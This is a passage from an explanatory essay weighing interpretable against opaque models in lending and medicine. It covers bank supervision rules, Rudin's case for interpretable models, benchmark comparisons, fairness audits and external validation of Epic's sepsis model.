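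The Act's rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to high-risk uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. On that timetable, no lender has yet had to comply with Article 13, and no court has had to decide how much transparency is enough.

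### The questions bank supervisors ask

Bank supervisors expect banks to manage model risk by testing, documenting and monitoring the models they rely on. In a Bank for International Settlements paper, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only a couple mentioned explainability, but many implied it by calling for directors to understand a model well enough to challenge it, developers to document its theory and assumptions, and independent validators to judge whether its design was sound.

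If the invented lender were a bank, a validator could ask why its scorecard penalises a late payment more heavily than it rewards an account, and compare the answers with what loan officers know about borrowers. She could not ask a similar question about a weight of −0.7 in the first layer of the neural network. The Dutch supervisors have identified a related problem in the bank capital rules, under which a model's results should be "plausible and intuitive". A complex model can estimate a risk better than a traditional one and still produce results that people find odd.

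Banks also have to examine riskier models more closely, and complexity counts towards the risk. The guidelines therefore require the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call somewhat ironic. The requirement makes some sense, though, because a bank can find the faults in a short scorecard with little scrutiny.

Models from outside vendors pose an even harder problem. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, about half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used because it came from third parties. The American guidance then in force and the Japanese guidelines allowed banks to adjust their checks in such cases. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates was much stricter. It said that a bank must not consider a vendor's model fit for purpose unless the bank fully understands it.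 Taken literally, this requirement would exclude any neural network.

cdbf.ch, a Swiss banking-law site, goes further and concludes that, if supervisors applied the existing rules strictly, they would in effect prohibit the most advanced models. Supervisors don't always do so. Intesa Sanpaolo, a large Italian bank, has used machine learning to calculate the capital it must hold against credit risk. But machine learning also includes models much simpler than a deep network.

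Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would openly relax the rules. They suggest that a bank should first have to justify a complex model by showing how much better it performs than a simpler one. If it is unambiguously and significantly better, the supervisor could accept it even though it falls somewhat short of the usual standard of explainability. In return, the bank would have to test often whether the model gives consistent results, monitor its output, and install automatic "circuit breakers" that stop it in extreme situations. For the most important uses, the bank would also have to be ready to abandon the model quickly.

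The proposal covers only models with a "limited" gap in explainability, but there is no agreed way to measure that gap. The paper notes that there is also no universally accepted test of whether an explanation is correct. A supervisor could easily grant a waiver to one bank and refuse it to another with much the same model. The paper expresses its authors' views and does not bind any supervisor.

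### A floor under the model's answer

Bank capital is a special case because a supervisor can limit the damage from a wrong model without understanding how the model works. Capital is the part of a bank's funding, mainly shareholders' money, that absorbs losses before depositors lose money. The riskier the bank's loans, the more capital it needs. Some banks are allowed to estimate the risk with their own models, which gives them a reason to prefer models that make their loans look safe.

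The international Basel III rules include an output floor. A bank that uses its own models must count its total risk as at least 72.5% of what the standard method would give. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest setting a stricter floor for complex AI models, or letting banks use them only for certain types of loan.

Suppose a bank's risk-weighted assets are $1 billion under the standard method and $600 million under its neural network, and the minimum capital is 8% of risk-weighted assets. The stricter floor of 85% is hypothetical.

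| Rule | Assets that count | Minimum capital |
|---|---|---|
| The network's own figure | $600 million | $48 million |
| Basel III floor of 72.5% | $725 million | $58 million |
| Stricter floor of 85% | $850 million | $68 million |

Under the stricter floor, the bank's minimum capital can't fall below $68 million, however badly the network underestimates the risk. But if the network's estimate is right, the bank has to hold $20 million more than it needs, which gives it less reason to develop a good model. The method also works only for totals, so no floor could protect an individual applicant from a wrongful refusal.

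### A lighter touch in American guidance

American bank regulators relaxed their guidance on model risk on 17 April 2026. The *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7, which had set expectations for banks since 2011. The Federal Reserve issued it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

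Validators should still ask whether a model is conceptually sound, but the regulators now accept that examining its theory may not always be practical. For some models, they suggest interpretability measures or benchmarking (comparison with other models). The lender could run its scorecard and its neural network on the same applicants and investigate the cases where the results differ.

Such a comparison would expose some errors but miss any that the two models share. If a branch had recorded late payments wrongly for years, both models would have learned from those records and would agree. Interpretability measures also have weaknesses, at least if a bank takes the term to include SHAP. In these respects SR 26-2 resembles the waiver that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues proposed, but it lacks most of the waiver's safeguards. For example, it doesn't require a complex model to be clearly better than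 a simple one.

The guidance on model risk for banks doesn't strictly require anything. The Federal Reserve states that supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, although they can act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or violations of the law. The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Banks still have some reason to be cautious about complex models, because regulators continue to treat complexity as a source of risk that calls for more rigorous testing.

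The regulators left generative and agentic AI out of the guidance because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". (Agentic AI carries out tasks in many steps with little supervision.) The exclusion neither bans nor authorizes their use, so a bank that wants to assess loan applications with a language model has to work out suitable controls itself. This leaves the most opaque systems with the least guidance. If the bank rejects an applicant based on the model's assessment, it must still give her specific reasons.

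The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, also withdrew several older documents, including a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models and a 2021 handbook for bank examiners. Under the handbook, a bank whose model was hard to evaluate had to determine whether the model was explainable enough for its purpose. The OCC added that the regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems, so more guidance may follow. Canada has kept closer to the traditional approach. Its supervisor published a final guideline in September 2025 that explicitly covers AI models and takes effect in May 2027.

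It is hard to tell how many models these expectations have kept out of use. Supervisors and banks discuss individual models in confidence, so outsiders seldom learn that a supervisor has rejected one, or why. The public evidence is indirect. In an industry survey cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, financial firms raised explainability more often than any other issue when discussing AI with their supervisors. Banks also seem reluctant to use AI for critical business, especially in dealings with customers. A bank may give up a neural network because it is worried about its supervisor, or equally because it distrusts a model that its own staff can't explain.

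## How much accuracy an interpretable model gives up

A bank that replaces its neural network with a scorecard will have fewer questions to answer from its supervisor, but it may also refuse more good borrowers and approve more bad ones. Rudin calls it a myth that interpretability must cost accuracy, and builds on this an argument against opaque models:

1. If the data form a table whose columns mean something to people, such as income or late payments, an interpretable model can usually be about as accurate as an opaque one.
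2. Post-hoc explanations are not faithful to what an opaque model calculates.
3. When a decision can cost people their liberty, health or home, a false explanation can do serious harm.
4. High-stakes decisions should therefore use interpretable models.

Rudin supports the second premise by arguing that if an explanation matched the network in every case, the lender could use the explanation instead. This is too strong for a counterfactual, which can be exactly true of one applicant, but the errors of LIME and SHAP give the premise some support.

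The argument depends mostly on the first premise. If a scorecard predicts as well as the network, the network gives the lender's customers no benefit that could justify even a small risk of false reasons. If the scorecard predicts worse, the lender has to weigh the people it would wrongly refuse using the scorecard against the people who would get a wrong explanation using the network.

### Rudin's examples

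In records from Broward County, Florida, a short list of rules predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again within two years about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A program called CORELS derived the rules from those records. They predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. They predict no arrest for everyone else. The longer COMPAS form also gives clerks more chances to make mistakes. If they mistype one entry in a hundred, nearly three COMPAS forms in four will contain an error.

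This is weaker evidence against neural networks than it may seem, because the short list matched a model that was secret but not necessarily complicated. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin notes that, judging by its documentation, people could follow it if the company published it.

A 2018 FICO competition is closer to the invented lender's situation. Entrants had to predict defaults with an opaque model and then explain it. Rudin and colleagues submitted an interpretable model instead and won one of the prizes. Rudin reports that interpretable and opaque models performed equally well on FICO's data.

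Interpretability can even improve accuracy. When Rudin helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. Reading the models revealed errors in the records, some of which dated from the 1890s, and false assumptions about how the records were produced. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

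### Why a simple model may be among the best

Rudin explains such results with the idea of a Rashomon set, the set of all models that are almost as accurate as the best one. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) defines the set by a threshold on the training loss, a measure of a model's error on the data used to build it. If *F* is the collection of models under consideration, *L(f)* the loss of model *f*, and *f\** the model with the lowest loss, the Rashomon set is

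*R(ε)* = { *f* in *F* : *L(f)* ≤ *L(f\*)* + *ε* }

The model's builder chooses *ε*, the extra error they will accept. Suppose the lender tries four models on 1,000 past loans and accepts one percentage point of extra error, or ten more mistakes.

| Model | Mistakes | In the Rashomon set? |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 100 | Yes |
| Small decision tree | 106 | Yes |
| Scorecard | 108 | Yes |
| "Approve anyone with no late payments" | 150 | No |

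The lender can choose the tree or the scorecard and lose very little accuracy. If it accepted no more than half a point of extra error, neither would qualify.

Simple models are scattered among the complex ones, so a large Rashomon set (the set of good models) is likely to contain a simple one, roughly as any stretch of the number line longer than one contains a whole number. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves the claim about models under assumptions that in effect require the simple ones to be spread densely enough. The proof doesn't guarantee that a person can understand the simpler model, or that anyone can find it.

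*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) attributes large Rashomon sets to noise. Whether a borrower repays depends partly on illnesses and lost jobs that no application form can record. Two people with identical forms may therefore have different outcomes, and no model can predict both correctly. The more such cases there are, the less a complicated model can gain from fine distinctions between applicants. A lender can run several very different algorithms, and if they perform about equally well, its Rashomon set is probably large.

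### A dangerous rule about asthma

The best-known case for interpretable models comes from medicine. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. Rich Caruana, who worked on the project, described it with colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). On one dataset, a neural network scored 0.86 and a simple statistical model 0.77. The score is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.

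Another of the models consisted of readable rules, including one that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Asthma patients in the records did die less often than other patients, because hospitals had usually sent them straight to intensive care. But a hospital that followed the rule would have sent them home.

The neural network had presumably learned the same pattern from the same records. The researchers could have corrected that one mistake, but they worried about others that nobody could see, so they decided the network was too risky to use on patients. More tests on the same hospitals' records would not have helped, because a model that treats asthma as protective predicts those records more accurately.

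In 2015 Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on the records of about 14,000 pneumonia patients to predict their risk of death. The model has a curve for each feature, showing how risk changes with its value, and a few tables for pairs of features. It adds up the values from these to get a prediction. Its AUC, a measure of how well it ranks patients by risk, was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.846 of a random forest, an opaque model that combines many decision trees. The additive model also learned the misleading pattern that asthma lowers the risk of death, but doctors could see this on a chart and remove it.

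A readable model helps only if people read it correctly. The people who found the asthma rule knew enough medicine to recognise it as absurd. In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell and colleagues used data from two areas of public policy to test how well people understand models. They asked participants to predict a model's output and name its most important feature, among other tasks. Opaque models could be as understandable to them as interpretable ones, and extra information about a model sometimes made them perform worse. The study found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but its results also do not support the assumption that a simple model is always easier to understand.

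### New rivals for tables

Rudin made the argument in 2018, and opaque models for tabular data have improved a great deal since then. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 kinds of model on 51 real datasets selected from 1,053 candidates. It rated them with the Elo system used in chess, in which a model gains points by beating others. A default random forest is set at 1,000 points, and a model with a 400-point lead over another should win ten comparisons for every one it loses.

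Some of the strongest new models are neural networks that developers have trained in advance, mostly on artificial tables of data. A lender gives the network its past loans and a new application, and gets a prediction without training a model itself. TabPFN is the best-known family.

| Model | Can a person follow it? | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Linear models | Yes, if they are short | 856 to 919 |
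| Random forest with default settings | No | 1,000 |
| Explainable boosting machine, an additive model like Caruana's | Mostly | 1,202 to 1,292 |
| Highest-rated method in 2025 | No | 1,569 |
| TabPFN-3.5, autumn 2026 | No | About 1,860 |

The rating for TabPFN-3.5 is 1,859 according to Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, and 1,866 in its developers' own report, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026).

The best additive model would beat the default random forest in about five comparisons out of six, so an interpretable model can be better than an opaque one. But the additive model would lose to the best method of 2025 about five times in six. It would lose to TabPFN-3.5 more than nine times in ten, though this estimate is rough because the two were rated against different sets of methods.

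Elo ratings don't measure the margin of a win. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) gives an idea of the margins, with average scores across 49 datasets of 0.854 for TabPFN and 0.828 for XGBoost, a popular opaque model built from decision trees. A readable model might be further behind. Even a small margin affects many people at a large lender, since one percentage point of accuracy across 100,000 applications means 1,000 more correct decisions.

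Rudin's first premise therefore needs qualifying. A good interpretable model for tabular data is often nearly as accurate as the best opaque one, but equal accuracy is no longer the norm. This weakens one of Rudin's policy proposals, a ban on opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A company whose neural network was very slightly more accurate could avoid the ban. Rudin's milder proposal would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A regulator could then decide whether any gain in accuracy justifies using the opaque model.

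Some researchers are trying to make neural networks easier to follow. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network for data in tables that was more accurate than other interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested. It matched XGBoost on some datasets and was slightly less accurate on another. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, changed the last step of a pre-trained network so that each prediction is a weighted average of past outcomes. On 55 datasets, the modified network was about as accurate as existing networks of its kind. A lender could use it to show an applicant which past borrowers had the most weight in her refusal. The lender still could not explain why those borrowers were treated as similar to her, because the network's earlier steps remain opaque.

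### Images, speech and text

The first premise applies only to tables with meaningful columns. A pixel in an X-ray has no meaning on its own, so a scorecard with points for each pixel would be useless and unreadable.

Rudin hopes that interpretable models can succeed with images too, and describes a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with typical examples. It may label a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because the bird's head, throat and feathers resemble those of clay-coloured sparrows in the training photographs. The network actually uses these comparisons to reach its answer, and networks of this type have been about as accurate as the opaque ones they were based on. A person can check whether two heads look alike but can't follow how the network measures the resemblance, so the model is only partly interpretable.

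No existing readable model comes close to the best neural networks on speech or free text. No scorecard can transcribe a phone call or summarise a contract. A ban on opaque models would therefore mean giving up these uses or handing them back to people. Lenders would lose much less from a ban, because most of what a lender knows about an applicant fits in a table.

### The work of building a simple model

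Rudin concedes that good interpretable models take more work. One way to produce a scorecard is to look for the whole-number points that minimise

prediction error + *λ* × number of features used

The constant *λ* sets how much an additional feature must reduce the error to be included in the scorecard. If the error is the share of cases the model gets wrong and *λ* is 0.01, the reduction must be at least one percentage point. With ten features and points from −10 to 10, there are about 17 trillion possible scorecards, too many for a computer to try them all. Rounding the numbers from an ordinary statistical model tends to give poor results. One of Rudin's medical collaborators spent months trying to build a scorecard by hand. Newer programs can find the best one, or nearly the best, within minutes if the number of features is moderate, but someone who knows the subject still has to choose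 and define the features.

Rudin answers that, in high-stakes decisions, an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model. That is probably true for society as a whole, but the lender pays the analyst, while applicants suffer most of the harm from wrongful refusals. A vendor has even less reason to build an interpretable model, since few customers would pay a licence fee for three rules that fit on a card. Rudin suggests paying the developer a lump sum and then publishing the model, which might suit a court system better than a market with many competing lenders.

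### When simplicity creates inequity

Many people favour simple models because unfairness is easier to see in them. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) proved that simplifying a model can itself be unfair. In their theory, a simple rule, such as a small decision tree, sorts applicants into cells using only some of their features and gives everyone in a cell that cell's average score. One group is at a disadvantage because fewer of its members have the features that go with high scores, not because group membership itself makes a difference.

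Suppose 200 applicants look identical apart from their record of paying rent, which the lender ignores to keep its rule short. Of those with a good record, 90% would repay a loan, compared with 60% of the others.

| Group | Good rent record | Poor rent record | Average chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged | 80 people | 20 people | 84% |
| Disadvantaged | 40 people | 60 people | 72% |

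The short rule gives all 200 the same score, 78%, so the 40 disadvantaged people with good rent records can't show that they are better risks. If the lender has money for 40 loans and chooses at random, about 31 borrowers will repay, and about half of the loans will go to the disadvantaged group. If it lends to those 40 people instead, 36 will repay, and the disadvantaged group will get all the loans.

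Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed that such an improvement always exists. For any simple rule of this kind, there is a more complex rule that, at every approval rate, selects applicants who are at least as qualified on average and selects at least as many from the disadvantaged group. At some approval rates, it does strictly better on both counts.

Their second result is that ignoring information can tempt a lender to discriminate. A lender that knows the rent records learns nothing more from an applicant's group, but one that ignores them can improve its predictions by favouring the advantaged group, because 84% of that group would repay, compared with 72% of the other. Kleinberg and Mullainathan see a parallel in an experiment on American laws that stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. The racial gap in callbacks grew after these laws took effect, perhaps because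 employers used race to guess who had a record.

This is a strong argument against dropping informative features, but a weaker one for neural networks. The theorem guarantees that a better complex rule exists, but the lender may not choose it. Suppose the lender takes rent records into account for everyone. Its 40 loans would go to people with good records, only a third of whom belong to the disadvantaged group. Its predictions would improve, but that group's share of the loans would fall from a half to a third. To improve both accuracy and the group's share, the rule in the example has to use group membership, which the law often forbids. The theorem also doesn't cover interpretable models that don't sort people into cells, such as an additive model that uses all the features.

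### Limiting the lender or auditing it

A regulator who wants equal treatment and accurate predictions could also let the lender use a complex model and check it. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, compared this option with a requirement to use simple models. In their theory, the lender wants the most accurate predictions. The regulator also wants something else, such as a smaller gap between the scores of white and minority applicants. The lender's model is too complicated for the regulator to understand in full, but she can understand a short linear formula with a few features. She has two options:

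- She can limit the lender to such a formula, which gives her complete control.
- She can allow any model but audit a short formula that approximates it, and require the weights in that formula to have the values she wants. The lender decides everything the formula doesn't capture.

Let *p(x)* be the regulator's ideal score for an applicant with features *x*, and *d(x)* the difference between the lender's ideal score and hers. Let *s(x)* be a short formula, chosen separately on each side to fit as closely as possible. The audit is better for the regulator exactly when

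average of (*d(x)* − *s(x)*)² < average of (*p(x)* − *s(x)*)²

The left side is the disagreement that the audit misses. The right side is the accuracy the regulator loses, by her own standard, when she insists on a simple model. Suppose the simple model would add 20 units of squared error. She should allow the complex model if the audit leaves 5 units of disagreement uncorrected, but insist on the simple one if it leaves 30. A limit on complexity is therefore inefficient unless the lender's aims are far from hers in ways that an audit can't detect, or a simple model is already nearly ideal.

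Blattner and colleagues proved that an audit works best when it uses the features that best predict the disagreement. When the concern is a difference between groups, these are the features that best predict group membership. A general-purpose explanation instead uses the features that account for most of the model's output. In their example, a hiring model scores applicants on their degrees and on gaps in their CVs. If degrees affect the scores most, a general explanation will describe their effect. But if women have more gaps and the employer is worried about discrimination, the employer needs to know how the model treats gaps.

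They tested this on about 300,000 credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. The complex model combined many decision trees and used 518 features, while the simple one was a linear formula with five. Each audit also looked at five features. The table is for a lender that approves everyone whose estimated chance of repayment is at least 85%.

| What the lender may use | How much more often it approves non-minority applicants | Mean squared error |
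|---|---|---|
| Any model, no audit | 4.5 percentage points | 0.0934 |
| Simple model, lender's choice | 1.8 points | 0.1103 |
| Simple model, regulator's choice | 1.0 point | 0.1142 |
| Any model, general-purpose audit | 0.9 points | 0.1025 |
| Any model, audit aimed at the gap | Less than 0.1 points | 0.1031 |

Both audits produced a smaller gap and more accurate predictions than either simple model. The targeted audit almost eliminated the gap and was only very slightly less accurate than the general-purpose one. In a second test, the regulator cared about losses in a recession. The audits again did better than the simple models by her standard, but targeting made hardly any difference.

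However, the comparison puts simple models at a disadvantage. A linear formula with five features is about the simplest an interpretable model can be, and Rudin objects to comparisons that use an outdated interpretable method. An additive model with thirty well-chosen features might have closed much of the accuracy gap. The regulator also has to know in advance what the conflict is about. An audit designed to detect racial gaps could easily miss a model that penalises people with disabilities. An audit also does not give a refused applicant the reasons for her refusal.

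### What banks weigh besides accuracy

People who work with these models in finance see the choice as involving more than accuracy and explainability. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed twenty of them between April and November 2025, including developers, managers and people with oversight roles. The researchers asked each to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, regulatory compliance, cost and speed, and to explain the order.

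Most treated accuracy and compliance as conditions a system has to meet before anyone considers its other merits. Some ranked compliance low only because they took it for granted. Ease of understanding determined whether colleagues would use a system. One developer had to put SHAP charts into words for a bank's business staff, who were used to the weights of a simple statistical model and couldn't follow the charts. Cost and speed set practical limits. For example, searching for counterfactuals can be expensive with a large model.

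The people Evite and colleagues interviewed mostly described needing accuracy, compliance and ease of understanding. The paper calls this a trilemma, though the word normally means that one can have only two of three things. Accuracy and explainability can still conflict, and one participant would have given up some accuracy for a model that was easier to explain. The interviews also show that rules can settle the choice of model first. Two employees of one bank said that European authorities do not allow opaque models such as neural networks in decision-making, though the actual rules are less strict. At a bank in Asia, where regulators asked fewer questions, a developer said that opaque credit scoring had helped to expand the bank's credit card business by 40%.

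The study's twenty participants, most of them at European institutions, can't represent the whole industry, and Evite and colleagues did not analyse the rankings statistically. They cite earlier research in which financial firms worried that a more complex model would mean a long approval process with their supervisory authority.

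## Whether testing can replace explanation

The hypothetical lender could publish test results instead of trying to explain its neural network. The results would show how often the network is wrong, for which groups, and how it compares with the scorecard and with human loan officers. The idea has serious defenders in medicine, where people already rely on treatments that nobody can fully explain.

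### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain.

London contrasts medicine with bridge-building. Engineers understand the forces on a bridge so well that their explanation of a design is good evidence that the bridge will stand. Medical explanations have been less reliable. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A had more cancer and more deaths than those who did not, although many people had expected large doses of vitamins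 to prevent disease.

London concludes that where knowledge of causes is patchy, a careful test is better evidence than a plausible explanation. A hospital that chooses a less accurate model because its doctors can follow it will miss illnesses that the more accurate one would have caught. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" when there is no evidence of a benefit that offsets this harm.

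He wants developers to name the exact task a system is for, much as a drug has approved uses, and to test it on data from varied places. They should then compare it with current practice in a trial and keep checking it afterwards. On this view, the network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk was correct about who dies under the usual treatment. The mistake would have been to use it to decide who needs that treatment, which nobody had tested it for. This is a fair explanation of the mistake, but a readable model revealed the danger before any hospital sent asthma patients home, whereas a trial might have revealed it only afterwards.

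*On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) sets out and disputes a related argument that Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made in 2021. They criticise the explanations that doctors get now, such as a heat map that colours the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the network. The map doesn't show which feature of those parts mattered, so a doctor will probably assume it was the one she would have noticed herself. They would rather protect patients through "thorough and rigorous validation" on as many different populations as possible. They still see some use for explanations. In a talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi recommended using them to audit and monitor systems.

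Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that testing and explanation can be used together. Trials are slow and expensive, and an explanation can help a developer discard an implausible model before a trial begins. They add that the problem with heat maps applies mainly to images. If an explanation highlights a blood sugar level or a late payment, the reader knows what it refers to.

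Researchers can also test whether explanations help doctors. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when they also saw heat maps. It also cites studies in which explanations made people rely too much on the system or perform worse. On this evidence, a hospital should test the explanations along with the model.

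The comparison with medicine is weaker for loans. Doctors and patients usually want the same result, so a trial that measures patients' health measures what both care about. A lender can be satisfied with a network that approves few bad loans, even if it refuses many people who would have repaid. To estimate how many such people there are, the lender would have to approve a random sample of rejected applicants and pay for the defaults.

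### What the refused applicant wants to know

Suppose the lender does all this and finds that its network judges 95% of applicants correctly. The woman with one account and an income of $60,000 still can't tell whether she is among the other 5%.

If the lender has overlooked her second account, she can spot the mistake from a list of the data it used. But if her data are correct and the network's assessment of her is wrong, she needs to know the reasons for the refusal in order to contest it, as the CJEU recognised in CK's case.

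An applicant may also want to know what to change. She can't learn this from tests on other applicants, but she can learn it from a counterfactual, which identifies a change to her application that would have led to a different decision. A counterfactual is both a test result and an explanation.

Testing is better than explanation at uncovering discrimination. Suppose that, among applicants who would have repaid, the network refuses 10% of the men and 20% of the women. Each refused woman could receive a truthful letter about her income, but none would discover the pattern, which appears only when someone compares the groups. The comparison doesn't prove that the network refused a particular woman because of her sex. The lender could change her recorded sex and run the network again, but that would miss any discrimination that works through her other data.

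Tests are less useful for predicting how the network will perform under new conditions. Suppose banks start giving every customer a second account automatically. Having a second account would then no longer indicate a borrower's experience, but the network's results on past loans would look just as good. Anyone who knew how heavily the network relies on accounts could predict the problem. Tests on records from other years and regions would help only if something similar had happened in those years or regions. Monitoring would eventually catch the problem, but only after the lender had made some bad loans.

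Finally, the applicant may want reasons because she thinks the lender owes them to her. Holm discusses an imagined patient for whom an opaque system recommends removing both breasts. Her doctor can assure her that the system is very accurate, but can't tell her why it recommends this treatment over the others, so she can't weigh the reasons against what matters to her. Holm accepts that validation may be enough for some medical decisions, but not for those that doctor and patient should make together.

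A loan applicant doesn't share in the bank's decision, but she still has an interest in a fair procedure. Even Babic and colleagues, who think that enthusiasm for explanations in health care is overstated, accept that a less accurate interpretable system may sometimes be "the price we pay for procedural fairness", in a passage quoted by Pearson. Neither an error rate, however low, nor an empty explanation can meet the demand for a fair procedure, though an empty explanation may appear to. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) describes a 1978 experiment in which people were more willing to let a stranger jump the queue for a photocopier if the stranger gave a reason, even one as empty as having to make copies.

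### Whether people get off more lightly

Zerilli and colleagues suspect a double standard in the demand for explanations. A loan officer can always give a reason for a refusal, but it may not be the real one. They quote a researcher who says that a well-dressed young applicant has a better chance than an unshaven one with a human credit checker. No officer would give that reason in a refusal letter. Judges, too, sometimes settle on a fair outcome first and look for a precedent afterwards.

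Zerilli and colleagues still want people to have a right to an explanation. They object to rules that demand an account of a machine's inner workings, since human judges don't have to explain how their brains work. In 2018 a House of Lords committee wrote that an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life was unacceptable unless it could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Zerilli and colleagues would accept the kind of explanation people normally give each other, such as the main factors and their rough importance. They think the standard should depend on what is at stake, whether a person or a machine decides. But they accept that a stricter standard for machines would probably be justified if machines became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

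One reply is that a single algorithm can decide millions of cases. Zerilli and colleagues answer that a supreme court's rulings also bind a whole country. But a supreme court hears arguments and publishes its reasons, unlike the lender's network.

Using one network widely also makes errors uniform. Suppose each loan officer wrongly refuses one good applicant in twenty, for reasons peculiar to that officer. The chance that three officers all refuse the same good applicant is 1 in 8,000. If three banks use the same network and it wrongly refuses the same share of good applicants, the chance that all three refuse a good applicant is 1 in 20. Real officers share many prejudices, which makes the true difference smaller. Uniform errors are also easier to find, because a tester can run the network on a million applications, and easier to fix, because one correction applies wherever the network is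 used.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that machines may be as transparent as people, but argues that what remains hidden in them is more dangerous. Human minds work in much the same way everywhere and have changed little over time, so people know which prejudices to expect from one another. AI systems differ in their data and goals and change quickly, so they may discriminate in ways nobody thinks to look for. This is a good reason to look inside a network as well as test it, since testers usually compare only the groups they already worry about. The argument is a weaker defence of human decision-makers, because knowing about a prejudice doesn't stop it.

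People can also answer questions. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* describes the ability to probe a doctor's decision in conversation as part of the difference between an opaque person and an opaque algorithm. The answers may be wrong, however. In experiments by Johansson and colleagues, people chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter then secretly handed them the other picture and asked them to explain their choice. Most didn't notice the switch and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. But when they chose again later, they kept picking the face they had defended.

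Their reasons were false accounts of their original choices but became true of their later ones. Similarly, a loan officer who blames a refusal on a short credit history has some reason to treat the next applicant the same way, and her colleagues can criticise her if she doesn't. A reason that LIME produces has no effect on the network's next decision. But the network is easier to test, because the lender can run the same case through it a thousand times with small changes, whereas an officer remembers the applicant and may want to look consistent. A regulator could also hold the lender to its stated reasons by checking whether later decisions fit them.

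### An outside test of a secret model

A seller's test results are hard to trust unless someone else can repeat the tests. Epic Systems, an American company that sells software for patient records, released a model in 2018 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the predictions of Epic's sepsis model for 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance, "substantially worse" than Epic had reported. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reports that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms, and that Epic disputed the study.

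Both sides may have calculated correctly. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. A lender could similarly improve its figures by choosing a convenient definition of default.

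The secret model was a logistic regression, not a neural network, and it added up weighted factors much as the lender's scorecard does. One factor was whether the patient was receiving antibiotics. Doctors who order antibiotics usually suspect an infection already, so the model was partly predicting what they knew. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) names this as one possible cause of the model's poor performance. A published list of factors would have let doctors raise the problem before anyone ran a test.

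Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, which makes it harder to follow, and hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Logistic regression | Many decision trees |
| AUC in the 2021 study | 0.63 | Not yet released |
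| AUC in the 2026 study | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Epic's own figures for version 2 | | 0.83 to 0.86 |

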